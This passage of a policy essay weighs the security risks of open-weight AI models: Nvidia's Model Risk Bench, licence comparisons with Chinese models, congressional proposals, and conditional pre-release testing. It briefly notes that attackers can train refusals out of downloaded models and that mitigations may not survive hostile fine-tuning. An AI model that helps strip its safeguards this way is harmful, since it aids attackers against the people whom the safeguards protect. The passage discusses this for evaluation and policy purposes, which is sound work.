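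In June CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to patch the riskiest flaws first, ExecutiveGov reports. This makes sense when AI finds more flaws than staff can handle, but the order does not cover private hospitals or local water companies. They would probably gain more from automatic updates and extra technicians than from another tool for finding flaws, because a router in a small office may stay unpatched if staff forget about it.

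Early access also leaves some defenders out. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that guardrails on closed models can stop people from using the models to find and patch security holes. Programmes such as Daybreak address this concern only for approved organisations.

### Tools from Nvidia and its partners

Companies that publish or use open-weight models have begun building shared tests. Nvidia introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition, in July 2026 and moved it to the Linux Foundation in September. On 1 December Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, which it developed with Microsoft, Cisco, Hugging Face, Scale AI and other partners. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that it combines a list of risks, tests for them, and further training aimed at the weaknesses the tests reveal. It is publicly available on the code-sharing site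 GitHub.

The company Artificial Analysis has added the list of risks to its Safety Index, which compares open and closed models. Its tests use both harmful and legitimate requests, so a developer cannot score well by making a model refuse everything. This should help a bank or hospital choose a model and improve the copy it runs. It would do much less to restrain someone who wants a dangerous model and can train the refusals away. The description of Model Risk Bench mentions checking the effects of mitigations, but not whether they survive hostile fine-tuning. Adding that test would make the tools far more useful to a developer deciding whether to publish a model.

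Nvidia and Microsoft both gain if customers believe open-weight models are safe. Microsoft sells access to them, and Nvidia sells chips, publishes its own models and is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Publishing the tools on GitHub lets outsiders check the tests, but it would be better for an independent body to decide what counts as a pass.

Nvidia is also trying to make its open models better at security work. Its Nemotron Coalition, launched in March, includes CrowdStrike and has added the security companies ReversingLabs and Veracode, which will contribute data and expertise. Veracode's founder, Chris Wysopal, told Infosecurity Magazine that Nemotron could help developers prevent flaws from reaching finished software. Some of the improvement may help attackers, as with other training meant for defence.

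### Whether more American models would lower the risk

American developers already publish open-weight models, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, but Uren judges them to be "just not as good" as the Chinese ones. Chinese licences are also less restrictive. The Manhattan Institute reports that, among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 per cent of Chinese models carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29 per cent of American ones. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) examines whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, and concludes that the United States lacks a competitive alternative.

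Several groups want the government to support open-weight models. By early September, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was advancing in Congress (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter published by NVIDIA, calls for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for public investment in shared training data, tools and tests. Microsoft's version of the letter argues that open weights create competition among cloud companies and chipmakers as well as model developers. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs across many industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). These arguments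 are mostly about price and choice, and they would hold even if open models made hacking somewhat easier.

The House report recommends a national initiative that would give American open-weight developers public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and a federal market for their models. It would also give them lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren welcomes the plan but expects lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic to hate the training access, because it would let developers of open models legally distil closed ones. The open models might also gain some hacking skill, even if the government excluded exploits from the training material.

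The Manhattan Institute proposes giving the leading laboratories the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, because businesses are reluctant to build on a model that may never have a successor. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation, a check that most proposals to increase the supply of open-weight models lack.

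The model must be good enough to attract people who now use Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and harmless to the laboratories' other business. The Manhattan Institute believes such models exist but admits that the range is narrow. It may be narrower still for coding models, because the ability to complete long programming tasks also helps with exploits. If evaluators held back every model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, developers who wanted the strongest coding model might keep choosing GLM-5.3. Releasing such models because GLM-5.3 was already available would add little risk at first but could give attackers a better starting point for fine-tuning.

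Attackers can choose the best model for the job from any country, so publishing another one does not reduce their options. An American release that is worse at hacking than GLM-5.3 therefore leaves them about as capable as before, and a better one shortens the capability lag. American models could help the companies that adopt them more. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so replacing a DeepSeek agent with a more resistant American one could make a company harder to attack.

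In an article for the Hudson Institute, Hsu says Chinese authorities have reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to their models, including unreleased ones. Hsu opposes an American ban in response and wants the United States and its allies to publish their own models on a dependable schedule. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, however, an American release could become the most capable model that attackers can download, and delaying or withholding it would protect people more than it does now.

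The government could use public support to gain some influence over whether developers publish their models, without requiring a licence. It could offer computing power or contracts only to developers who let outsiders test a model before publication, including after hostile fine-tuning, and who agree to hold it back if the results are bad. A developer could refuse the support and publish anyway, but a start-up that needs thousands of processors might accept. Whether such conditions are adopted depends partly on the new Congress. Republicans wrote the House report, and they lose their majority in January. In *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, Johnson (2026) reported that Democrats were planning investigations and new safety rules, while Republicans complained that the government was failing to enforce existing laws.
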